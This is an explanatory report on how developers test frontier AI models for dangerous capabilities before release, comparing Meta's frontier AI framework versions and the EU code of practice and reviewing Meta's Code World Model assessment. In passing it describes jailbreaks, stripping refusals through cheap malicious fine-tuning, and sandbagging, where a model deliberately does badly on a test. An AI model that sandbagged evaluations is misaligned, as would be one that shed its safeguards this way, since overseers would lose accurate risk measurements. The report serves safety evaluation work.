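# Evaluating an AI model as it will be released and as an attacker could equip it

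## What is tested before a model is released

Developers of the most capable AI models test each new one before release for skills that could help someone cause severe harm. The tests focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on hacking, and on the model's ability to do long tasks, including AI research, without supervision. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published safety frameworks that name in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filters, monitoring and checks on who gets access. The test results help the developer decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back.

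Testers first describe a threat actor, a person or group who would use the model to cause harm, in terms of skill, money and access. They then write a threat scenario, a step-by-step account of how that actor could use the model to cause severe harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes three common ways of testing against such scenarios. The quickest takes days and compares the new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. A "bottleneck" assessment tests for one skill that would-be attackers need but lack, such as a laboratory technique. The most expensive method simulates a large part of the scenario and compares how novices perform the steps with and without the model.

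Whichever method they choose, testers have to decide exactly which version of the model to test. The version they prepare, which Meta's framework calls the asset, includes the model's settings, tools, the software around it and any extra training.

### The model and its scaffold

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It needs separate software, called a scaffold or harness, to open a file or search the web. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in enough detail for a reader to follow a single turn.

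Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The scaffold builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools (a command line, a planning tool, web search and anything the user has connected), a note on which folders the model may write to, the current directory and, last, the user's request. The model may first output a tool call, in this case a request to run the command that prints the README. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times in one turn. The turn ends when the model sends the user a message without calling another tool.

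The scaffold also manages memory. Codex resends the earlier messages and tool results with each request, so the prompt keeps growing. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can process in one call. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. A poor scaffold can omit information needed for the task at this point, even if the model is good.

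Testers usually add a stopping rule of their own. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, let their hacking agent go through 20 rounds of action and feedback by default, after which the attempt counted as a failure. An agent's score therefore belongs to the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. (Anthropic separates the agent's harness from the "evaluation harness", the software that hands out the test tasks, records the attempts and grades them.)

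### Why default settings can mislead

The obvious test is to run the model as customers will get it, with the settings unchanged. This is a fair test of the product, but there are at least three ways it can go wrong as a test of what an attacker could do.

A model may refuse a question about pathogens because of its safety training, so a refusal tells the tester little about how well the model could answer. Attackers can get round refusals, most easily with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model to do what its developer trained it to decline. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reported that sophisticated attackers got past a model's safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Developers therefore keep helpful-only models for testing, which are versions trained to refuse rarely or never. Some developers also give these versions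 extra training in the dangerous skill being tested.

The model may also lack tools. With internet access or specialist software, it can pass an assessment that it failed without them, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a model that fails with today's tools may pass with tools released later. The model may also fail because the tester capped the number of rounds or the amount of text, whereas an attacker sets his own cap. Wei and colleagues list other things an attacker can change in an agent: the prompt, how the scaffold plans and divides up the work, the number of attempts and, if he has the weights, the model itself. The measured effects of such changes are sometimes large.

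Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools, scaffolds, repeated attempts and training. It has no natural end, since another week of work on a scaffold might always reveal more. The Frontier Model Forum suggests matching the effort to what the relevant adversary would realistically do, given their resources and alternatives. For a lone novice, this may mean common jailbreaks and off-the-shelf tools, while for a well-funded group it includes retraining the model to remove its safeguards. The Forum also asks testers to sort failures by cause. Some come from a clumsy prompt or a broken tool, which an attacker will easily fix. An attacker might overcome others occasionally but not reliably, and a few reflect a real limit of the model. Testers who mistake a broken tool for a real limit make the model look safer than it is, but they can also overstate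 the danger by counting something that no plausible attacker would manage to bring about.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends testing both the underlying model and the complete system, because filters and other safeguards change how the system behaves. Tests of a helpful-only model don't measure whether those safeguards work, while tests of the product on default settings miss what the model can do once someone has bypassed them.

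### What each release approach lets an attacker change

How much an attacker can equip a model depends on the release approach, which is how people get access to the model. An app gives users a text box. An API (paid programming access) lets them send requests from their own software, so they can build their own scaffold while the model stays on the developer's machines. With open weights, anyone can download the model's parameters, run them and retrain them. The deployment context consists of the release approach and the tools, safeguards and users that come with it.

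| Release approach | Prompts | Own scaffold and tools | Fine-tuning (extra training) | Removal of safeguards | Can the developer withdraw or repair the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff only | Staff only | Authorised staff only | Outsiders would have to steal the weights | Yes, unless someone has stolen the weights |
| App | Yes | No, the developer supplies them | No | No, though jailbreaks may get round them | Yes |
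| API | Yes | Yes | Only where the developer offers it | In part: fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but the developer keeps its filters and monitoring | Yes |
| Limited partners | Yes | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Yes if the developer hosts the model, no if partners hold the weights |
| Open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: a corrected version helps only those who choose to adopt it |

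The distinction between hosted and open models is less sharp than the table suggests. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning, which customers can use to weaken the model's safety training. Restrictions on who may download a model can also fail. The paper cites Meta's LLaMA 1, which showed in March 2023 how hard it is to enforce limits on who uses a set of weights.

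Open weights differ most in the last column. The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, close an account, tighten a filter or take the model down. If it releases the weights, it can ask hosting sites to stop further downloads, but users keep their existing copies and can pass them on. Being able to reverse a release gives the developer time to react to harm that builds up gradually, but the Frontier Model Forum observes that it does much less against sudden, severe harm.

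Open weights also put the model in front of every kind of threat actor at once. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sort these actors into four tiers:

- ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made software
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine
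- professional teams, able to do full retraining and build agents
- well-resourced actors, with skills, data and computing power comparable to a developer's own

Running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes hardware and expertise that most people lack, but one capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Stripping them is often inexpensive. A small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's refusals, and an attacker can even prompt the model to write those examples. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, and should set lower limits for it than for a hosted model of the same ability. Evaluators can imitate this attacker through malicious fine-tuning, which means retraining the model themselves to remove its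 refusals or build up a dangerous skill.

A developer can also keep a model closed at first and open it later. Z.AI says it first let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model, then opened wider access and an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The order matters because a developer cannot take back weights once it has published them.

### Marginal and absolute risk

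Once testers know what a model can do, they still have to decide what to compare it with. Absolute risk is the risk that a model poses regardless of what else is available. Marginal risk is the risk that its release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. For example, if three rival models can already guide a novice through some dangerous procedure, a fourth with the same skill poses little marginal risk, but its absolute risk is as high as theirs.

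Testers usually use a search engine as the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a chatbot and a web search may both accurately answer a question about making explosives, so testers should look at what the chatbot supplies beyond the search results. For other harms, the Forum considers an absolute measure more useful. For example, whether a system shows harmful bias at all can matter more than whether it shows less than a competitor.

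For open models, Kapoor and colleagues divided the assessment of marginal risk into six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and the actor, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They note that this does not refute the six studies, but it helps explain disagreements in the field. For example, one researcher shows that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, another replies that the information is already on the internet, and each is right about the step they examined.

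The choice of baseline can decide the result. If open weights are compared with an API release, their marginal risk depends on how well the API's safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they work well. Relying on marginal risk alone is also a problem, because small increases over successive releases can add up to a large one even though each looked acceptable when its developer assessed it. Tse and colleagues concede this, though they use marginal risk to decide how much testing a model needs, with the heaviest testing for a release that exceeds the best closed models.

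### Counting attempts

Language models do not give the same output every time, so an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Testers therefore run each task repeatedly and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the agent has made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all failures. Take an agent that succeeds in 3 of 12 attempts. For a single try, C(9, 1) / C(12, 1) is 9/12, so pass@1 is 25%. For four tries, C(9, 4) / C(12, 4) is 126/495, and pass@4 comes to about 75%.

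A shorter calculation uses the observed 25% directly: 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. Chen and colleagues showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that this shortcut consistently underestimates the answer, so they used the formula above.

Published scores are averages over many tasks, so they don't show how much an agent would gain from more attempts. A pass@1 of 25% could mean that the agent solves every task a quarter of the time, in which case more attempts would help a great deal, or that it always solves a quarter of the tasks and never the rest, in which case they wouldn't help at all. A score of zero on a task is also weak evidence that the agent can't do it. An agent with a true success rate of 5% will fail all of 12 attempts more than half the time, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100. Scores with different values of k, the number of attempts,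 are not comparable, and Wei and colleagues found k = 10, 12 and 30 in three assessments of frontier models.

Whether pass@1 or pass@10 is the realistic figure depends on the target. Wei and colleagues write that repeated attempts help only if the attacker can start afresh each time and can tell when an attempt has succeeded. Both conditions hold for someone taking apart a program on their own computer or guessing the password behind a stolen hash (a scrambled form of the password), because failed attempts have no consequences and success is obvious. The realistic value of k is close to 1 when a login page locks the account after several failures or a network blocks an intruder's address after a clumsy probe, and the attacker then has to practise elsewhere first.

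Some attacks also require the agent to succeed every time. Anthropic measures this with pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time will succeed in all three of three attempts about 42% of the time.

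## What Meta's framework and the EU code of practice require

Meta's framework and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice both describe in some detail how a developer should prepare a model for testing. Meta wrote its framework for its own use and revised it heavily in April 2026. Independent experts wrote the code to help developers comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Both documents require the test to reflect how people will get access to the model and what they could add to it. Meta's framework also contains a numerical test for hacking skills, so a reader can follow a model from its first score to a release decision.

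### Meta's rule of February 2025

Meta (2025) published version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework* in line with safety commitments it signed in May 2024. The framework covers hacking and chemical and biological weapons. For each area, Meta lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent and the threat scenarios that could lead to them. In one scenario, an AI system breaks into a fully patched company network and steals the company's most valuable secrets without human help, for much less than such a service costs on the black market. In another, a small group with little training carries out complex laboratory work.

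Section 4.2 of Meta's framework sets the rule on testing. Meta starts with the "target release approach", which could be use inside Meta and its products, release to a few trusted partners, or full release for open research and development. Testers then prepare the model to take account of the "current ecosystem", meaning the tools and scaffolds that a given attacker could use to make it more capable. Meta may also consider what the attack would cost and whether the attacker could get enough computing power, restricted materials or a laboratory.

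These considerations conflict. Suppose Meta plans to publish a model's weights and worries about a group of novices who want to make a toxin. Free agent software and a search tool belong in the asset because the group could install both in an afternoon, and they will probably raise the model's score. The group's lack of a laboratory suggests a lower risk, because even a model that explains every step might not enable them to make a weapon. Version 1.1 gave no instructions for weighing one against the other.

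The phrase "current ecosystem" limits the test to tools that exist when Meta runs the test. In version 1.1, Meta said it would also account for capabilities "such as automated AI R&D" that might make further enhancements easier. For example, a model that can do AI research might help users build a better scaffold for it after release.

Meta left most of the practical decisions open, including how many attempts a model would get, how good its scaffold had to be and whether testers would retrain it. It also left the pass mark to expert deliberation, because it thought that current evaluations couldn't support fixed numbers. Meta later tested its Code World Model with two tools and no retraining. Some other companies promised less. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies and found a commitment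 to full elicitation in seven, including Meta's.

### What version 2 adds and drops

In April 2026 Meta replaced the document with version 2, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced that the new standards apply to open models, controlled API access and closed models. The testing rules compare as follows.

| Subject | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
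|---|---|---|
| Release approach | Meta tests under the target release approach and gives three examples | The same, with five examples |
| Tools and scaffolding | Those in the current ecosystem that a particular threat actor might use | Those in the current ecosystem that could enhance the model, with no mention of a particular actor |
| Other models | No mention | Meta may explore risks from combining the model with others |
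| Money, computing power, materials, laboratories | Meta may take them into account | Meta may take them into account |
| Automated AI research | Meta accounts for it as a source of later enhancements | No mention here, but a danger in its own right under "loss of control" |
| Extra training for the test | No mention | Meta will train the model in the dangerous domain if it might release the weights or a fine-tuning API |
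| Tests of agents | No mention | Task-optimised scaffold, generous token budget, review of transcripts |

Some of the additions are optional. Meta "may" study combinations with other models and "may" use a helpful-only version, so an assessment could omit either and still comply with the framework. Combinations matter because an attacker can split a harmful project into pieces that look innocent on their own, then send the hard pieces to a capable model with strong safeguards and the rest to a weaker model that refuses nothing. Testing either model alone would miss what the two can do together.

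Meta commits more firmly to retraining. If it is considering releasing a model's weights, or might offer a fine-tuning API, it will train the model in the dangerous domain to estimate the most an attacker could get it to do. For a hacking test, this could mean training on solved security exercises. Since the commitment applies while Meta is still considering the release, the company can't put off the training until after it has decided.

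For tests of agents, Meta will supply a scaffold optimised for the task and make sure the model has been trained or prompted to use tools. The agent gets a generous budget of tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. The budget extends "up to the maximum context length" or to the point where more tokens no longer improve performance. A scaffold that shortens old messages, as Codex does, lets an agent keep working after it has filled its context window, so a test that ends at one full window may stop while the agent is still making progress. Staff then read the transcripts for failures that an attacker could easily fix, such as a tool that returned an error every time.

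Meta deleted the sentence on automated AI research from section 4.2. The framework now covers AI research only under loss of control, a new risk area, which Meta defines as people no longer being able to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. In the relevant scenario, AI development speeds up so much that new capabilities emerge faster than the company can evaluate them. Meta first tests a model on software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. If the model completes them consistently, Meta then tests it on research tasks typical of a senior research engineer at the company.

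A model below that level could still be good enough at AI research to help an outsider improve its scaffold. In version 1.1, Meta promised to take this into account when it tested for hacking or weapons skills. Version 2 removed that promise, and Meta didn't list the deletion in the attached change log. Meta still makes a general promise to assess how a model's capabilities "might be enhanced".

Version 2 also applies to more models. Version 1.1 covered models more capable than any existing model. Version 2 covers any model that Meta trains with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and any that is likely to surpass Meta's own existing models in one of the risk areas.

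### Thresholds and baselines

Meta rates each model's risk as moderate, high or critical. Under version 1.1 of its framework, Meta was to release moderate-risk models, withhold high-risk models and stop developing critical-risk models. A model was critical if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario (the scenario wouldn't occur without the model) and Meta couldn't mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment context. A model was high-risk if it gave significant uplift, a large improvement in someone's ability to carry out the scenario, but didn't make the scenario possible.

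In version 2, a model is high-risk if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which requires only that the model be a material factor. It is critical if its continued development could contribute in this way, or if its deployment would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk. The critical level is therefore easier to reach than in version 1.1, but the consequences are milder. The instructions are now "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with mitigations", and Meta can proceed at either level once it has confirmed that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. Meta already intended under version 1.1 to reduce the risk of high-risk models to moderate, so the change for them is smaller than the new labels imply. Version 1.1 was stricter about critical models, because it required Meta to pause development while it investigated.

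A commenter on Zach Stein-Perlman's *Meta Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a LessWrong post, pointed out a logical problem with the old boundary between high and critical risk. Meta treated an outcome as new if nobody could yet bring it about at that scale or cost. Any help that makes an attack cheaper makes it possible for someone on a smaller budget, so a model that gave significant uplift would also "uniquely enable" the attack at the lower price. On that reading, every high-risk model would also count as critical. Version 2 avoids much of the problem by distinguishing danger that arises during development from danger that arises only on deployment.

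Stein-Perlman objected to the baseline in version 1.1, which measured uplift against existing resources, including existing AI models. Meta could therefore release a dangerous model if another company's model was already dangerous in the same ways. Version 2 partly closes this loophole. An outcome now counts as new if nobody could bring it about without general-purpose AI, and the hacking scenarios compare an attack's cost with what is feasible without frontier AI. But Meta kept its old definition of an uplift study, in which the control group may use existing AI models, so a study could find little difference between the two groups because both had help from a dangerous model.

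### A model in Meta's cyber test

The procedure for hacking skills is the most exact part of version 2. How much elicitation Meta does depends on the release approach:

- for internal use and continued development, testers assess the base model
- for an app or an API, they add scaffolding and relevant tools
- for open weights or an API with fine-tuning, they do all of this and also fine-tune the model

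Models tested for internal use get the least preparation, although Meta's staff can give a model any scaffold and someone who stole the weights could retrain it. The general rule in section 4.2 is that agents should have a good scaffold in any test, so it is unclear how little scaffolding the internal test may use.

The model starts with "simple" capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), security exercises in which an agent proves its success by finding a hidden piece of text. Each has a single target, minimal defences and a solution of a few steps. Some come from past competitions or from Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level tasks. If the model's pass@10 is below 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower and requires no harder tests. If the model reaches 75% in any category, it gets a provisional high rating for that deployment, and Meta holds the deployment back until the harder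 tests are complete. (One sentence in the procedure has this backwards and sends models "below" the threshold to the harder tests, but the rest of the text is clear.)

The 75% trigger is easier to reach than it sounds. If all the tasks in a category were equally hard for the agent, a success rate of about 13% per attempt would be enough, since the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or roughly 75%. This suits a screening test, because a false alarm only means that Meta does some further testing, whereas a dangerous model that scores below the trigger gets no further tests for these scenarios.

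In a hypothetical case, Meta plans to offer a model through an API that doesn't allow fine-tuning. With a good scaffold and tools, the model scores 70% on cryptography, 62% on web security and 55% on reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Meta rates it moderate or lower and can open the API. Later, Meta considers publishing the weights, so its staff fine-tune the model on hacking tasks and repeat the test. The cryptography score rises to 79%, which gives the open release a provisional high rating. The open release can't go ahead, but the API's rating doesn't change.

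The complex tasks are closer to real attacks. In one, the agent must break into a network of several machines with standard defences, gain higher privileges, move from machine to machine and complete its objective while evading basic detection. Meta also checks whether the agent can automate any step that currently holds attackers back, and whether it can find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a code base of realistic size.

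Meta gives two examples of results that would confirm a high rating. The agent might complete at least one of the network tasks from start to finish, measured at pass@10, without triggering an alert, or it might produce working code that exploits a critical vulnerability in popular software. Meta's general standard is "reliable and consistent success", but an agent can satisfy pass@10 with one success in ten attempts. The network example is therefore more cautious than the general standard, under which a tester could give the same agent a lower rating.

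Meta can add safeguards to a model it rates high-risk and assess the risk again, so the rating may fall to moderate. For hacking, the safeguards include classifiers that screen requests, limits on use, identity checks and special access for defenders. Most of these depend on Meta running the model, so Meta has far fewer ways to lower a high rating for open release.

Meta sets no comparable score for dangerous skills in chemistry and biology, though it compares the model with experts where possible. It does give example figures for safeguards. On BioTIER, a test with requests that could support the development of biological weapons, a model should refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical range of adversarial attacks. The second figure allows unsafe answers to up to 60% of attackers' requests. Meta says it may raise these figures where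 the capabilities or the deployment increase the risk.

### The EU code's rule on elicitation

The European Commission describes the code of practice as a voluntary tool. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The AI Act treats these models as a source of "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that can spread through the many products and services built on them. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four such risks that every signatory has to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

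Under Appendix 3.2, signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" to minimise under-elicitation, where testing draws out less than the model can do. The techniques must also minimise deception by the model, such as sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Testers can adapt scaffolds, tools, rate limits and the computing power the model uses while it answers, and can use fine-tuning and prompt engineering. The glossary places the state of the art beyond best practice, so copying what other developers do isn't enough.

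Whatever techniques they choose, testers have to match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the relevant threat scenario. They also have to match the expected use context, for instance by giving the model an equivalent scaffold or access to the same tools. This context includes integrations with other software that the developer is planning or considering. It also includes integrations that people already use for similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

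Suppose a company releases a model through an API and advertises it as a plain chatbot. If the company knows that customers have connected similar models to command lines and browsers, it has to test its own model with those tools too, unless it can rule out the same use. Meta's promise to account for tools in the current ecosystem could lead to the same test, but Samwald and colleagues are more specific about which tools count. Unlike Meta, they don't explicitly promise domain-specific training for open-weight models, but a tester would almost certainly have to do some retraining to match an attacker who can retrain the model.

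Appendix 3.4 covers the access and time that good elicitation takes. Where appropriate, evaluation teams get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version. They also need enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the scores. The appendix describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with limited exceptions, such as when the model is no more dangerous than one that has already gone through the process.

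Signatories report the results to the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing these models. They explain how they elicited the model and provide at least five random samples of its inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official who reads the samples might notice that a low score came from refusals or a broken tool. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they also have to include a safety margin for under-elicitation and for capability improvements after the assessment. Meta does not promise a comparable margin.

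### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. In September 2026 the European Commission's list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI were not on the list, so several of the best-known developers of open-weight models have not committed to Appendix 3.2.

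Meta publicly refused to sign the code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the code created legal uncertainties and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). METR found no commitment to full elicitation in the policies of Cohere and xAI, although both signed the safety chapter, so a signature doesn't guarantee that a company has a detailed policy of its own.

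Meta still has to obey the Act, whose obligations for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Following the code is one way to demonstrate compliance, though it isn't conclusive proof. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance another way. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission can request information, demand access to a model and order a recall. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

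The Commission enforces the Act, not the code, so it can't hold Meta to the wording of Appendix 3.2. But it can ask Meta how it tested a model, and the appendix is an obvious standard for judging the answer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) already used that standard to compare the elicitation reported by eight developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the safety chapter may shape expectations of AI developers worldwide.

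### Whether a developer can choose a convenient context

Both documents tie the test to a deployment context, over which the developer has considerable influence. Version 1.1 of Meta's framework required Meta to stop development only if it couldn't mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". Stein-Perlman argued that Meta could easily avoid having to stop by proposing a narrower context, or by pointing to safeguards so aggressive that they would make the model much less useful. For example, a model that would pose a critical risk with open weights might not pose one in an app with heavy filters, in which case Meta could continue to develop it.

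A narrow context also reduces the amount of testing. If Meta proposes only an app, its testers don't have to fine-tune the model for the cyber test, and they may never learn that it would have passed the 75% trigger after fine-tuning.

The rule makes sense for an app that offers only a text box. Users can't fine-tune a model that way, so a test that assumed they could would overstate the app's danger. The rule becomes a problem if the developer later widens access or the weights leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA 1 did in 2023.

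In Version 2, Meta promises to update a model's preparedness report, the published account of its risk assessment, when a change in circumstances materially alters the assessment, such as a move from a closed deployment to an open release. Meta will also publish a report when it adds tools, scaffolds or new kinds of input that materially increase dangerous capabilities. Each rating in the cyber test applies to a given deployment scenario, so Meta can't reuse an app's rating for open weights. These commitments matter in practice because Meta has released its Muse models in an app, through a developer interface and as open weights.

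The new definition of critical risk also helps, because a model can now be critical for what might happen during its development, whatever Meta plans for its release. In chemistry and biology, the definition explicitly includes theft of the weights and use inside the company.

The reply is weaker on timing. Meta promises to update a report "promptly", which allows the update to appear after the change. Signatories of the EU code must complete the new assessment and the updated report before they put a deliberately changed model on the market. Meta commits to assessing the remaining risk before each deployment, so it should finish testing before release even if it publishes the report later. Outsiders can't check this until they see the report.

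Version 2 also requires no new report for "non-material" fine-tuning, scaffolding or tool integration, even if it increases capabilities in the risk areas. The changed model keeps the underlying model's rating, and Meta decides which changes are material. Several additions could each seem too small to matter but together raise a model's score on the simple hacking tasks from 65% to 80%.

Meta's framework isn't entirely clear about how far proposing a narrow deployment limits the test. In one passage, Meta promises to assess the upper bound of risk with the tools available "for the proposed deployment scenario". In another, it promises to assess the model "across plausible development and deployment contexts". If Meta tested for every plausible context, it would gain little from proposing a narrow deployment, because it has often published model weights and couldn't easily call an open release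 implausible. However, the cyber procedure produces a rating only for the deployment under consideration.

Stein-Perlman's objection has less force against the EU code, because the code counts known uses of similar models towards the expected context. A developer that offers only an app can still leave fine-tuning out of its evaluation if it can show that no relevant attacker could do it. But the code requires the developer to list in its report the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold, and to update the report if one of them occurs. If the case rests on users having no access to the weights, the developer has to state that in the report before it launches the app.

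## Code World Model, tested with two tools and no retraining

In September 2025, Meta published the weights of Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model for writing and reasoning about code, after assessing it under version 1.1 of the company's framework. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Song, Ney and colleagues (2025) described the tests and concluded that CWM posed no severe risks beyond those of existing models. The report is dated 24 September 2025 on Meta's page, but the arXiv copy of the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 11 May 2026, a month after version 2 of the framework came out. The later date is misleading because the testers worked under version 1.1 and compared CWM with models from 2025.

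Anyone who shares their contact details can download CWM from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Meta permits only noncommercial research, according to the download page, *Code World Model (CWM)*, but a licence won't stop an attacker, who can run a compressed copy of the model on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. According to its technical report, *CWM* (2025), Meta also published two earlier versions from partway through training to help other researchers build on the work. Song and colleagues give capability scores for one version, but an attacker could retrain any of the three.

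### How Meta prepared the asset

The testers took each model's settings from its developer's recommendations or published tests. They allowed answers of up to 65,536 tokens, the highest limit any of the developers had used. For the hacking tasks, they raised the temperature of Llama 4 Maverick, an earlier open-weight model from Meta, from its usual zero to 1. At zero, the model's output is nearly identical each time, so ten attempts would have shown little more than one.

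They also looked for the best system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. On a sample of the biology questions, they tried six options, from no prompt to one describing an imagined panel of three world-renowned experts. CWM generally did slightly better with a short prompt or none. On a molecular biology test, it scored 32.3% with no prompt, 28.9% with its default prompt and 28.8% with the panel prompt. This is a little surprising because Meta warns on the download page that the model may do significantly worse without its dedicated prompt. Prompts made a bigger difference on MASK, a test of honesty, where instructions to reason through conflicting demands raised CWM's score from 44.8% to 56.8%.

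For the hacking tasks, Song and colleagues built a minimal agent with two tools, Bash (a command line) and Python. The model wrote a block of code in an ordinary message, and the scaffold ran it and returned the result as the next message. The agent had ten attempts at each task and 15 minutes per attempt. They chose the time limit after observing that successful attempts usually finished well before it. This is good evidence that 15 minutes was enough for this agent, though an agent with a better scaffold might benefit from more time.

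The agent had only two tools in the Cybench tasks, but it could install other software from the command line. It had to find and operate everything itself by typing commands, and it had no purpose-built tools for reverse engineering, browsing, planning or memory. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this setup may understate what the models can do.

All four models had to use the same generic format for tool calls and were told never to use their own. This treats the models equally, but an attacker would choose whatever suits CWM best, and CWM's performance depends a good deal on the setup. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, *CWM* reports a success rate of 53.9% with Meta's own agent and 42.1% when that agent had only a command line. In Mini-SWE-Agent, the simple third-party agent that inspired the one in the hacking tests, it was 37.6%. Scores for repairing software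 don't carry over directly to hacking, but Meta's safety testers used an agent much like the ones in which CWM did relatively badly.

### The results

The testers compared CWM with Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, all of which people could already download.

| Test | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: tasks solved, of 40 | 10 (25%) | 7 (17.5%) | 10 (25%) | 11 (27.5%) | – |
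| Hack The Box: machines fully compromised, of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Hack The Box: average share of steps completed | 41.0% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 41.9% | – |
| Native code exploitation: tasks solved, of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 23.8% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 40.7% | 22.0% |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 31.2% | 39.4% | 33.2% | 48.1% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.7% | 41.8% | 38.5% | 47.4% | 33.0% |
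| BioLP-Bench: finding errors in laboratory protocols | 17.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 25.0% | – |
| Meta BioProtocol Proxy: protocols for harmless stand-ins for dangerous agents | 43.6% | 46.0% | 51.0% | 50.3% | – |

Hack The Box is a training platform on which users practise breaking into virtual machines. The testers told the agents about the target, the kinds of vulnerability it contained and the steps to complete. If an agent failed a step, they gave it the correct result and let it go on to the next. Even with this help, none of the four models fully compromised a machine.

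The native code tasks, which Meta wrote and kept private, mostly require the agent to exploit a flaw in a compiled program to run its own code on a remote computer. The models solved only easy ones. They lost track of long sequences of steps and often guessed when they could have used a debugger.

Song and colleagues write that CWM performed at or below the level of the other models. This is slightly too strong, because CWM solved more Cybench tasks than Llama 4 Maverick and beat Qwen3-Coder on BioLP-Bench by more than the margins of error. More accurately, on every test in the table, at least one existing model matched or beat CWM. That weaker claim is enough for Meta's argument if the same existing model is at least as good as CWM at everything an attacker needs. The best candidate is gpt-oss-120b, which matched or beat CWM on every line of the table.

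### How the scores led to a moderate rating

Under version 1.1, a model is moderate if it gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario, and Meta measured uplift against existing resources, including AI models. Song and colleagues argued that releasing CWM would add little because people could already download models at least as capable. They inferred this from test scores and didn't run an uplift study with people. Under Meta's definition, they didn't need to show that CWM lacked dangerous skills.

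The hacking results would probably have supported the same rating without any comparison, because an agent that can't take over one practice machine with this much help is far from able to break into a well-defended company.

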